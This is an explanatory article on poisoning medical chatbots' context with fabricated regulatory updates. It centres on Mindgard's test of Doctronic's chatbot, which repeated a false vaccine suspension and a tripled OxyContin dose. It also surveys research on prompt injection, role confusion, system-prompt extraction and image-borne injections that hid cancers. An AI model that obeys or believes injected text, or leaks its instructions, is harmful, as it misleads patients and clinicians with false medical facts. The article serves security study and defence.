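# Poisoning a clinical AI chatbot's context with fabricated regulatory updates

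## What a medical chatbot reads before it answers

In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a company that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, fed fake regulatory updates to the public chatbot of Doctronic, a health start-up whose software also renews prescriptions in Utah. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the chatbot then repeated the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended and tripled the usual adult dose of the opioid OxyContin.

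A medical chatbot is a large language model with ordinary software wrapped around it. The model does one thing: given a stretch of text, it produces the next token (a word or a piece of one), adds it to the text and repeats. Two things determine which token comes out. The weights are the numbers fixed in training, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The context is all the text the model reads before it writes its next reply. In symbols, the model computes

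$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{context};\ \text{weights})$$

A patient's messages to the chatbot add to its context but don't change its weights. The same was true of Mindgard's fake updates.

### One dosing question, part by part

Suppose an adult with a headache asks a medical chatbot how much ibuprofen she can take in a day. Products differ, but the arrangement here is roughly the general one that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, with medical parts added.

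Her question first goes through an input filter, which runs before the model. The filter may be a list of forbidden words or a second, smaller model trained to spot dangerous requests. It either passes the question on unchanged or triggers a stock refusal. Her question about ibuprofen for a headache should pass.

The software then builds the context, which starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. For this service, these might be to use plain language, keep to labelled doses and send anyone with chest pain to emergency care. Users don't normally see the system prompt, although Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told MedCity News (2026) that researchers can typically extract a chatbot's system prompt just by talking with it.

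Next, the software may look up what the service already holds on her, in a medical record or in the saved memory that many chatbots keep. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes such memory as a user-specific database that carries information from one chat session to another. The lookup uses her account details and returns a line of text saying that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner.

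The next step is retrieval, which means fetching documents from a store or the web and adding them to the context. The software searches the store using her question and gets back a passage from the drug's label, which in the United States sets a limit of 1,200 milligrams in 24 hours for adults treating themselves. The conversation comes last and includes everything she and the chatbot have written so far, ending with her question. The model keeps no separate record of the exchange, so the software sends the text again at every turn.

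By this point the input may be several pages long, even though the question was short. The model processes the instructions, the record, the label and the question as a single run of tokens. It replies that the label allows up to 1,200 milligrams, but that she should speak to a pharmacist or doctor before taking it with warfarin, because the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. The model almost certainly learned both facts in training, and the label supplies at least one of them. A reader can't tell which parts of the reply come from the label and which from training. Before the reply is sent, an output filter checks it and either passes or blocks it.

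Some services stop there. Others give the model tools by having the surrounding software recognise certain outputs as commands and carry them out. For the headache patient, the software might run a drug-interaction check, add the result to the context and have the model write again. NIST calls a system that loops like this an agent. The same mechanism lets a model draft a SOAP note (a clinical record in four parts: subjective, objective, assessment and plan) or a refill order. These outputs leave the chat, so it matters who checks them. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that human doctors were reviewing all of Doctronic's refill orders during the first phase of the Utah programme, and that the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills.

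### The knowledge cutoff

Fetching the label hardly matters for ibuprofen, because the model's weights already hold the figure. It does matter for anything that has changed since the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, give October 2024 as the cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-5. They ran their experiment on it in October 2025, so a year of approvals, warnings and revised guidelines lay outside its training.

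A chatbot that relies only on its training can give outdated medical answers. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) examined the systematic reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that pools the evidence on medical questions and revises its reviews as new studies appear. The verdict had changed for 512 of the 1,535 questions that had more than one version of the review. In 2011, for instance, the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they thought the drugs might help a little. Eight models answered the 512 questions with no documents to consult, and they gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem with a later cutoff date, because it comes from how training works.

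A single cutoff date is also a simplification. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that a model's effective cutoff varies across sources of training text and often differs drastically from the date the developer reports, partly because new web scrapes contain many old pages. Models are also unreliable sources for their own cutoffs. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's date with the date the model states and the date that testing suggests. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the developer's date was August 2023 and the model's was 2021. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025 and the model's was April 2024, while the test detected two breaks, in February 2023 and December 2024.

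A model's medical knowledge may not end sharply at its training cutoff. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 multiple-choice questions, each based on a difference between an older and a newer version of a clinical guideline. Accuracy fell steadily as the newer versions got more recent, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. The researchers suggest that this is because recent guidance has had less time to spread through the text that models train on. Vladika and colleagues found support for this explanation in OLMo 2, the only model whose training data they could search. Titles of older Cochrane reviews tended to appear more often in that data. So a model may have learned a dose limit introduced a few months before the cutoff much less well than the limit it replaced.

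Facts also don't seem to be clearly separated by date in the models' weights. When Guan and colleagues asked what a named older guideline had recommended, the models were only about a quarter to a half as accurate as they were on the current one.

Developers retrain models only from time to time, but a regulator can change a dose on any day, so a medical service has to supply newer information through the context, usually by retrieval. Retrieval is only a partial fix. Giving models search tools changed their accuracy on Guan and colleagues' questions by between −3.15% and +14.14%. Part of the difficulty could be finding the right document, a step that a later experiment removes. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 real guideline revisions, 152 of them changes to a dose or schedule,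 and gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. A typical failure was an answer that adopted the new recommendation but omitted a condition attached to it.

That shortfall is itself a safety problem, but the 98.0% matters more here. Models do respond to a revision placed in the context, and a medical service needs them to because it has no other quick way to keep up. But a forged correction can reach the model by the same route as a genuine one.

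### Jailbreak, prompt injection and context poisoning

Three terms cover attacks made through the context, and security writers don't use them consistently.

A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to break the rules its developer set. For example, a user might present a request as fiction to get the chatbot to explain how to make an illegal drug. A jailbreak doesn't have to involve a false claim about medicine, and the information the chatbot gives may be accurate, which is why the developer wanted it withheld.

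*Prompt injection* is text placed in a model's input to change its behaviour against the wishes of its developer or user. The attacker may be someone other than the user. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening model approves it. This is an indirect injection because the text arrives inside a document, whereas in a direct injection the user types it. It would be odd to call the CV trick a jailbreak, because the applicant never talks to the model and the developer allows the model to approve CVs.

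*Context poisoning* is putting false facts into the context so that later answers are based on them. In the headache example, if someone tampered with the service's store of drug labels so that the ibuprofen page showed a limit twice the real one, the chatbot would follow its system prompt exactly, quote the label it retrieved, and be wrong. The page would contain no command, and the model would have broken no rule it could detect. This is still prompt injection under the broad definition above, because someone planted the text to change the answer. Lee and colleagues used a similar method in their experiments, inserting invented guideline excerpts under the names of reputable sources.

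A fabricated update is a false notice that a medical rule, dose or approval has changed. It poisons the context by adding a false fact. It is also a direct prompt injection if a user types it to override the developer's instructions, and it works as a jailbreak if the chatbot then recommends a dose that those instructions forbid. Axios described Mindgard's methods as "jailbreaking".

Other documents define these terms differently. NIST defines a jailbreak by its aim (getting round restrictions on output) and prompt injection by its mechanism (mixing untrusted text with a trusted prompt), so one message can be both. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, treats direct prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing in an older entry, *LLM01*. Under OWASP's August 2026 edition, as described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*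 (2026), prompt injection can come from legitimate users as well as malicious ones. On that reading, a patient who pastes in a wrong dose by mistake may have performed a prompt injection, though calling that an attack seems a stretch.

"Poisoning" causes the most confusion. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers planted instructions and preferences as well as false facts. NIST uses "poisoning" only for attacks on the training stage, so its glossary entry describes a different attack, which, unlike context poisoning, changes the model's weights.

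### Why "baseline knowledge" misleads

According to Axios, the Mindgard researchers said they had altered the bot's "baseline knowledge" by feeding it fake regulatory updates. Taken literally, this would mean that the model itself had changed and that the next patient to log on would also get the tripled dose.

Suppose two people open the same chatbot. One enters a fabricated update about ibuprofen and then asks for the daily limit. The other just asks. The same weights produce both replies, and only the contexts differ. The second person gets the ordinary answer, and so does the first if he starts a new chat. To change the weights, he would need access that ordinary users don't have. NIST distinguishes query access, which anyone typing into a chatbot has, from control over the training data or the model's parameters. The Axios article also describes the threat as manipulation "within a session".

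It is easy to confuse text in a model's context with what the model learned in training. Even NIST's glossary describes retrieval as modifying a model's "internal knowledge" without retraining, right after explaining that the retrieved documents reach the model in context.

Saved memory can bring a false fact back in a later session, and Microsoft (2026) lists spurious "facts" as well as instructions among the things an outsider might plant there. The saved fact is still text in the context, which the model reads afresh each time. The chat itself doesn't change the model's weights, but a false notice could end up in a model's weights if a company later trained it on users' conversations.

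The phrase does describe how the attack looks from inside the poisoned conversation. Once the false limit is in the context, the model can use it much as it uses what it learned in training, even when answering questions that never mention the notice. A doctor reading the transcript might reasonably conclude that the model had been badly trained. Correcting a false fact in the weights would require retraining or some other change to the model, but once somebody notices a false fact in the context, the software can remove it by dropping the text that contains it.

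## The January 2026 test of Doctronic's chatbot

Mindgard tested Doctronic's free chatbot, not its refill programme in Utah, though news coverage tended to merge the two. Anyone can use the chatbot, anonymously by default, to ask about symptoms and treatments. The refill programme requires patients to prove who they are and show an existing prescription before the software assesses it for renewal.

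Doctronic described the chatbot and the refill software in a proposal attached to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the company and the state signed in October 2025. The company reported more than 14 million chats since September 2023 and tens of thousands of users a day, and it offered those users a video visit with a doctor for $39. The chatbot was therefore a large medical service even apart from the refill software.

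The Utah Department of Commerce announced the refill programme on 6 January 2026 in a news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, though Axios reports that it launched in December. Mindgard, a London company that grew out of Lancaster University, tested Doctronic's chatbot later in January.

### What the chatbot produced

According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, the researchers got the chatbot to disclose parts of its system prompt and its knowledge cutoff, and it then accepted "new guidance" supposedly issued after that date by an invented medical authority. The chatbot gave its cutoff as June 2024, which may be inaccurate because models often misstate their own cutoffs. That date left about a year and a half in which the rules could have changed without the model's knowledge.

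Axios reports three changed outputs. The chatbot repeated the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended. It listed 30 milligrams every 12 hours as the standard dose of OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. That is three times the typical level for most adults. It also reclassified methamphetamine as an "unrestricted therapeutic".

The OxyContin figure comes to 60 milligrams a day, while a new patient would normally start on 20. Some long-term opioid patients do take that much under a doctor's care because they have become tolerant, but the same dose could dangerously slow breathing in someone new to opioids. A reader without medical training would have little reason to suspect the figure, though they might question a recommendation of 3,000 milligrams.

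The chatbot's description of methamphetamine as "unrestricted" was false, but "therapeutic" alone would be defensible, because American doctors can prescribe the drug, rarely and under tight control, for attention deficit disorder and obesity. MedCity News also reports that the researchers obtained instructions for illegal drugs, but that is an ordinary jailbreak. The evidence of context poisoning is in the vaccine and dosing answers.

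News accounts differ slightly on what happened to the OxyContin dose. Axios refers in one place to the standard dose and in another to a patient's prescribed dose. SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn* describes an altered prescription that could go to a clinician in a SOAP note. Mindgard may have produced both a wrong standard dose, which might mislead anyone who asks for it, and a wrong dose in a note, which would be a false record about one patient.

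### From support ticket to news story

Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January saying that the issue was resolved. On 27 January the researchers told the company that the flaws were still there and that they planned to go public. The ticket was closed again on 29 January. Axios published the story on 4 March and reported that the researchers believed the flaws persisted.

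This chronology comes from Mindgard, and neither Axios nor MedCity News reports that Doctronic disputed it. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder and co-chief executive, told Axios that Doctronic welcomes responsible disclosure and that its security programme includes "ongoing adversarial testing". A company may test its own models carefully and still have a help desk that closes tickets automatically. Since the first reply was automated, nobody able to judge the report may have seen it by then. Either way, a support ticket marked "resolved" is poor evidence that an engineer had changed anything.

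### The dispute

The two companies mostly agree about the mechanism but disagree about what it means for patients. Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that he wasn't particularly surprised by the result and thought it reflected more on the whole industry than on Doctronic. Pavelle and his co-chief executive, the physician Adam Oskowitz, said the weakness is well known and common to language models.

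Pavelle's main reply was that Mindgard had tested a different system. He told MedCity News that the Utah version is "structurally different" because it takes medications from the patient's records, renews only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. Garraghan answered that Mindgard could not "prove or disprove the existence of another instance of the chatbot". An outside tester can't be expected to know more, but Garraghan was conceding that Mindgard has no direct evidence about the refill system.

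The signed agreement from the Utah Department of Commerce supports Pavelle in part. It sets out steps that an anonymous chat lacks, including an identity check and a lookup of the patient's latest prescription, so the refill process is different. However, Doctronic's proposal uses the name "health assistant" for both the AI that interviews refill patients and the product it already offered the public. It also argues that refills suited the assistant's current capabilities. This suggests, but does not prove, that the two services share a model or much of one, and the design could have changed between October and the launch. If they do share a model, false guidance would probably influence both, and the safety of the refill programme would depend on the checks around the model. The researchers similarly told Axios that weaknesses in the underlying system could matter if the guardrails failed.

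Pavelle's reply also does little to defend the public chatbot. A scope clause in the Utah Department of Commerce agreement excludes everything else on Doctronic's website from its terms. The identity check, the formulary (the fixed list of drugs the service may renew) and the phased reviews by doctors therefore apply to refills, not to someone who asks the free chatbot about an opioid dose. Doctronic may have put other protections on the chatbot, but the Utah safeguards don't address what Mindgard found there.

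Pavelle also objected that the whole demonstration took place in a single session and changed nothing for other users. He is right about that, because the false guidance was only in that conversation's context. SC Media likewise reports that most of the manipulations lasted only for the session, with the SOAP note as the exception.

Pavelle also argued that generated text doesn't authorise a prescription. He told Axios that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions before they are authorised nationwide, and that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note". This is a strong answer to Mindgard's most alarming example, because neither oxycodone nor methamphetamine is on the Utah formulary. The refill programme could not have supplied them even if the attack had worked on its model.

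That answer is less complete for drugs on the list. Pavelle acknowledged in MedCity News that "you never know" whether people might try to get improper doses of those, but he doubted there was much of a black market for statins. But the formulary also includes the blood thinner apixaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, and a wrong dose of either can seriously harm the person taking it. Pavelle says the refill software can't change any dose, whatever the chatbot writes. Mindgard didn't test that claim, and the news reports don't mention anyone else who did.

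The argument about prescriptions also leaves out people who believe what they read. A false report that vaccines have been suspended can discourage someone from getting vaccinated, even if no pharmacist or doctor is involved.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the refill pilot, largely sided with Doctronic. It told MedCity News that it had known of such risks before the pilot began and had designed the safeguards with them in mind. About three months into the pilot, the office posted an update on the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. It acknowledged that a third-party red-teaming report (red-teaming means attacking a system to test it) had found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage", but concluded that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm "to typical users". The update doesn't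 name Mindgard, although the description and timing fit. The conclusion is reasonable for typical users, who aren't trying to deceive the software, but it leaves open what a determined user could do and whether someone else's deception could affect a typical user.

### Who could be harmed

Someone who feeds a chatbot a notice they made up knows it is false. If the effect stays inside their own conversation, it's unclear who the victim would be.

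The most obvious motive for misleading one's own session is to get a drug. This shouldn't work for OxyContin through Doctronic, because of the exclusion of controlled substances and the physician's review. The user gets only text, which they might use to try to influence someone who can prescribe, and Axios mentions manipulated medical summaries as a risk. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe an opioid has other information, including the patient's history, and presumably wouldn't triple the dose because of a chatbot's summary. Drug seeking is a concern for any prescribing service, but Mindgard's test adds only a little to that concern.

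The risk is greater when one person supplies the text and another relies on the answer. Researchers have shown that this kind of interference is possible in other systems. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) showed that injected prompts could make models that read both medical images and text produce harmful output. BJGP Life's *Prompt injection attacks an inherent vulnerability of healthcare AI agents* describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that an attacker could exploit by sending the victim an email, even if the victim clicked on nothing. EchoLeak exposed private data and didn't involve false medical facts, but it is a clear case of indirect injection.

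Neither example involved Doctronic, and the news reports don't describe any way for an outsider to insert text into someone else's chat there. A third party would probably have to get the user to supply it. For example, someone might see a forged vaccine notice on social media, paste it into the chatbot to check whether it's true, and be wrongly told that it is. Mindgard's result makes this worth testing, but it doesn't show that it would happen. Its researchers had already extracted parts of the system prompt, which may have helped them, and an ordinary user wouldn't have done that.

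A doctor who reads a tidy clinical note written by the chatbot may not see the conversation that produced it, and so may not know that the dose came from a fake bulletin. Doctronic's defence relies heavily on doctors catching errors. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that this kind of supervision can become "rubber-stamp approval", especially where staff handle many cases and feel pressure to approve them quickly. The letter is about AI prescribing in general and doesn't discuss Mindgard's test.

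The early figures from Utah don't resolve the question. The State of Utah's slides for its medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI's recommendations as often as they agreed with each other. Good recommendations would produce that result, but reviewers who tended to defer to the AI might produce roughly the same one. A better test would be to slip some deliberately wrong notes into the queue and count how many the doctors catch. None of the news reports describes Mindgard or anyone else trying this, so the clinician case remains plausible but untested. A tripled opioid dose would also be easier to notice than many other errors, such as a smaller change to a less familiar drug.

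### How good the evidence is

Mindgard sells security testing for AI systems, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result against a company already in the news. Aaron Portnoy, its chief product officer, told Axios that preventing these attacks requires layered defences and continuous security testing, which is close to what his company offers. He also said that the targets were among the easiest he had broken in his career. Readers cannot check that remark, and it probably deserves little weight.

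There isn't much reason to doubt that the chatbot wrote what Mindgard says it wrote. Doctronic had good reason to deny the outputs if it could, but Pavelle instead told MedCity News that Mindgard had "demonstrated that a chatbot can be prompted to generate unsafe text". His objections were about which system produced the text and what the text could do.

Axios, MedCity News and SC Media don't report how many attempts the researchers made or what share succeeded. They also report no control conversations and no replication by an independent group. A language model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a published example might be the usual result or the best of fifty attempts. One success shows that the failure is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate an attack success rate or to compare Doctronic's chatbot with others.

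The simplest control would have been to ask the same questions in a fresh chat without the false guidance. This hardly matters for the vaccine answer, since it's very unlikely that the chatbot was telling ordinary users that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended. It matters somewhat more for the dose, because models sometimes get doses wrong without being misled. A more useful control would have been to give the chatbot the false guidance without first extracting its instructions. The test combined the two steps, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the fabricated update alone. That matters a lot in practice, because an update that works by itself could mislead someone who pastes it in by accident, while one that works only after the instructions are extracted is mainly a tool for attackers.

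Doctronic's own published evidence doesn't fill this gap. Its proposal in the Utah Department of Commerce agreement cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Pavelle and Oskowitz are among its authors, so it too has a conflict of interest. People seeking urgent care also usually have no reason to forge a regulatory notice, so a system could match doctors on nearly all of those visits and still accept a forged notice every time. The proposal's safety protocols include physician reviews, automated checks for made-up answers and alerts about dangerous drug interactions, but they don't mention adversarial testing. Pavelle's statement to Axios indicates that the company does such testing, but neither that article nor the one in MedCity News gives results.

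### After March 2026

The state documents that followed mention neither a repair to the public chatbot nor a repeat of Mindgard's test. When members of Utah's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the refill programme, they refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated 21 April, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. The State of Utah presentation lists an independent evaluation of the pilot and outside validation of Doctronic's reported data, but does not mention fabricated guidance. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state launched new health care pilots with outside evaluators in October.

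The state's agreement with Doctronic covers only refills, so its silence about the chatbot isn't surprising. The company would have been the one to announce any fix. Oskowitz told MedCity News about a "guardian", a second AI layer that monitors conversations in real time and can step in when something looks unsafe. It is unclear from the article whether the guardian was running on the public chatbot in January. If it was, it failed to stop Mindgard. If Doctronic added it afterwards, someone would need to rerun the test to find out whether it helps.

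## Why text typed by a user can pass for an official instruction

Doctronic's chatbot accepted guidance attributed to a nonexistent medical body, although the people who typed it had no authority over the service. The software around a model assembles the text the model receives, so it has a record of where each piece came from. The model's own ability to tell the sources apart is learned and imperfect. Even a model that tracked sources perfectly could repeat a false notice.

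### One sequence of tokens

The software assembles the context by putting a role marker at the start of each part to identify it as the developer's instructions, the user's message, or a tool's output. It then converts the whole text, including the markers, into a single list of numbers, one for each token.

A well-built service stops users from entering real markers, so a patient can't open a new developer section by typing one. But a marker is only a token in the list, and it can't force the model to treat the words that follow as coming from a particular source. The model learned what the markers mean from training examples, much as it learned what headings and quotation marks mean.

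A chatbot may have learned to tell roles apart in a slightly different way than its developer intended. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes two shortcuts models use to identify a role: the type of task in the text and how close the text is to the beginning of the context. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely more on a text's style than on its role marker to judge who is speaking.

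Programmers have solved a similar problem in databases. Suppose a pharmacy's website lets visitors search for a drug by name. The site sends the database a command written in a language called SQL. If the site pastes the visitor's text straight into that command, the visitor can read or delete records by typing text that the database runs as part of the command, an attack called SQL injection. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, a command written in advance with a blank for the drug name. The database works out what the command does before filling in the blank, so it treats whatever the visitor types only as a name to search for.

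In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that a language model doesn't separate instructions from data; it only predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and describes existing defences as attempts to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. He is right about the mechanism, but a model could still learn to make the distinction fairly reliably, and experiments are needed to find out how reliably.

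### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, began the main attempt to teach models the distinction. It proposed training a model to rank its inputs, with the system prompt above the user's messages and the user's messages above anything a tool returns, such as a web page. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction if it fits with the higher ones. In the paper's example, a chatbot that sells cars should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar.

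For compatible instructions, they split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, spread these across the levels, and trained the model to reply as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to reply as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one. GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned this way resisted attacks much better, but it also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

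Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI paper, state the rule exactly. They number the levels from the top down. Let $C_i$ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at level $i$, and let $B_0$ be all possible replies. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a medical service's system prompt restricts the model to labelled doses. The allowed replies are then the ones that keep to those doses. If a user asks for Spanish, the allowed replies narrow to those in Spanish. If a user demands a dose above the label, no allowed reply can satisfy the demand, so it has no effect. The formula defines what the model should do. The model doesn't compute these sets when it runs, and training only makes its reply more likely to fall inside them.

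### How reliably models keep to it

In early tests, models often failed to put the system prompt ahead of the user. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models from 2024 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt instruction to write at least ten sentences and a user instruction to write fewer than five. When given only one of these instructions, the models followed it between 75% and 91% of the time. When given both, they followed the system prompt's instruction in only 9.6% to 45.8% of cases, depending on the model.

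Newer models do much better, but they vary widely. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, five times each. On average, the models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over instructions in a tool's output in 69.6%. The researchers work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, but they scored most of the tests with fixed rules, and some of the results reflect well on the model makers.

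| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

So the choice of model matters a great deal, and a good score on one kind of conflict doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Resistance also varied with the type of instruction, which the averages don't show. The models resisted 94.0% of the time when a tool's output contained an instruction to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.4% of the time when it contained an instruction to misreport the tool's own information. The lower figure is a concern for medicine because a chatbot that gives medical advice does most of its potential harm through what it reports.

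*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system prompt and user instructions about format and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, as they should, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither.

Further training helps. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that a second model kept making harder, which raised its average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. They also paid 127 people to attack the model and let them revise their attempts. Against the original model, a single attempt worked 1.5% of the time, but the attackers eventually succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks, with an average of 33 attempts per task. Against the trained model, they succeeded on 11.7%, despite averaging 52 attempts per task. A low failure rate per message is therefore weak protection against a persistent attacker, though it better protects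 an honest patient who pastes in a forged notice once.

Official-sounding language may also weaken the ranking of system instructions above user messages. In the later version of *Control Illusion*, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that appeals to authority, expertise or consensus influenced the models more than the system and user roles did. They suggest that models pick up these social cues from the text they first train on, and that later training doesn't fully override them. If so, attributing a notice to a regulator gives it more influence than text in a user message should have.

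### Instructions hidden in medical images

An instruction can also reach a model as writing on an image. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* tested whether such writing on a medical image could make a model overlook a cancer. The researchers took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and tissue slides. They asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. In the attacked versions, they added an instruction to leave out the lesion in the typed request, on the image itself, or on another image shown just before it. Some of the writing was so faint or small that a doctor probably wouldn't notice it.

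Across 594 attacks, all four models became much worse at reporting the cancers. GPT-4o missed 22% of lesions on the untouched images and 89% under attack. The miss rate rose from 41% to 92% for Reka Core, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Faint writing worked about as well as clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core but less well on the two Claude models. Adding a request for ethical behaviour cut the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but didn't significantly help the other three models.

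Eighteen images is a small sample, but the effect is too large and consistent to be explained by which images the researchers chose. The result also shows a gap in the hierarchy. The doctor's request and the scan both reach the model as user input, so they have the same rank, and no marker separates the text in the image from the request to describe it. Wallace and colleagues had trained their model on text alone and left images to later work.

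All four models date from 2024. McCauley and colleagues' results suggest that the best current models would be harder to command in this way, but their tests used text, so they don't show whether the same is true for images.

### Why a secret system prompt is a weak defence

Mindgard's researchers extracted parts of Doctronic's system prompt before supplying the false guidance. Wallace and colleagues note that knowing a system prompt can help with other attacks. The prompt shows which misuse the developer foresaw and, by omission, what they missed. It may name the sources that the model is supposed to defer to. It also shows what official text looks like in that service, which helps an attacker if a text's style affects whether models treat it as authoritative. An attacker could learn much of this by trial and error, so having the prompt may mainly save time.

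Keeping the prompt secret is difficult because the model has to read it in order to follow it. The text is in the context whenever the model writes a reply. All the developer can do within the prompt is add an instruction not to reveal it, and that instruction is subject to the same failures as any other. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, system rules against disclosing information held 82.0% of the time on average. Suppose an attacker had an independent 18% chance on each try. The chance of at least one success in ten tries would be

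$$1 - 0.82^{10} \approx 0.86$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and some models rarely fail, but the attacker only has to succeed once. A filter outside the model could block replies that quote the prompt, though a paraphrase would still give the attacker most of the benefit.

Training makes it harder to extract a chatbot's system prompt. Wallace and colleagues reported a 63% improvement, one of their largest gains. But even a perfectly secret prompt would not protect a patient who pastes in a forged notice in good faith.

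### Obeying and believing

The experiments so far mostly measure one failure, obeying a command from someone without the authority to give it. A model can also fail by writing its later answers as though a claim were true when the person who made it had no authority to do so.

The service in the earlier example must keep to labelled doses, and the labelled limit for ibuprofen is 1,200 milligrams a day. If a user orders the chatbot to disregard the label and approve 2,400, the order conflicts with the system prompt, and a model that follows the instruction hierarchy refuses. Another user pastes in a forged notice that the labelled limit has risen to 2,400, then asks how much she can take. Neither the notice nor the question contains an instruction to break a rule. The model follows its instruction to keep to the labelled dose, but it takes that dose from the forged notice and answers 2,400.

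In Guo and colleagues' formula, the notice doesn't change the set of permitted replies, which are still the ones that give the true labelled dose. The model is wrong about which replies those are. It could score 100% on a test of conflicting instructions and still make this mistake, because there was no conflict between instructions.

Firmly separating commands from data, as databases do, wouldn't stop a fabricated regulatory update from misleading the chatbot. A parameterised query keeps a visitor's text from running as a command, but it doesn't check whether stored information is true. If someone with permission to edit a pharmacy's records enters the wrong limit, the database will return that limit to everyone who looks it up.

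The closest experimental comparison of the two failures comes from industry, in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026). Five models turned source material into documents such as chemical safety summaries and inspection reports, with text planted either in the source material or at the end of the request. Planted commands to override the original task worked on GPT-4o in 30% of trials, while planted falsifications worked in 100%. For a Claude Sonnet model, the figures were 0% and 45%. Most attacks of each kind succeeded against the three smaller open models.

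The researchers suggest that a falsification looks like ordinary use, since people often tell a model that some detail is wrong and needs changing. That seems plausible, but it also points to a weakness in the comparison. Their falsifications asked for a change as well as supplying a false fact, so they tested both whether the model obeys and whether it believes. The documents also weren't medical. The result does show that a model can reject every override and still let through nearly half of the false information.

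Training a model to be responsive to its users may add to the problem. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (Han, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly on their own. Five of the six switched to the wrong answer more often when the paragraph came from the user than when it appeared as the model's own earlier message.

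The researchers could compare the four open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, all four were most easily misled by a paragraph in their own earlier message, but afterwards three were most easily misled by the user. These models are of GPT-4o's generation and the questions tested general knowledge, so the effect may differ in size in a current medical chatbot.

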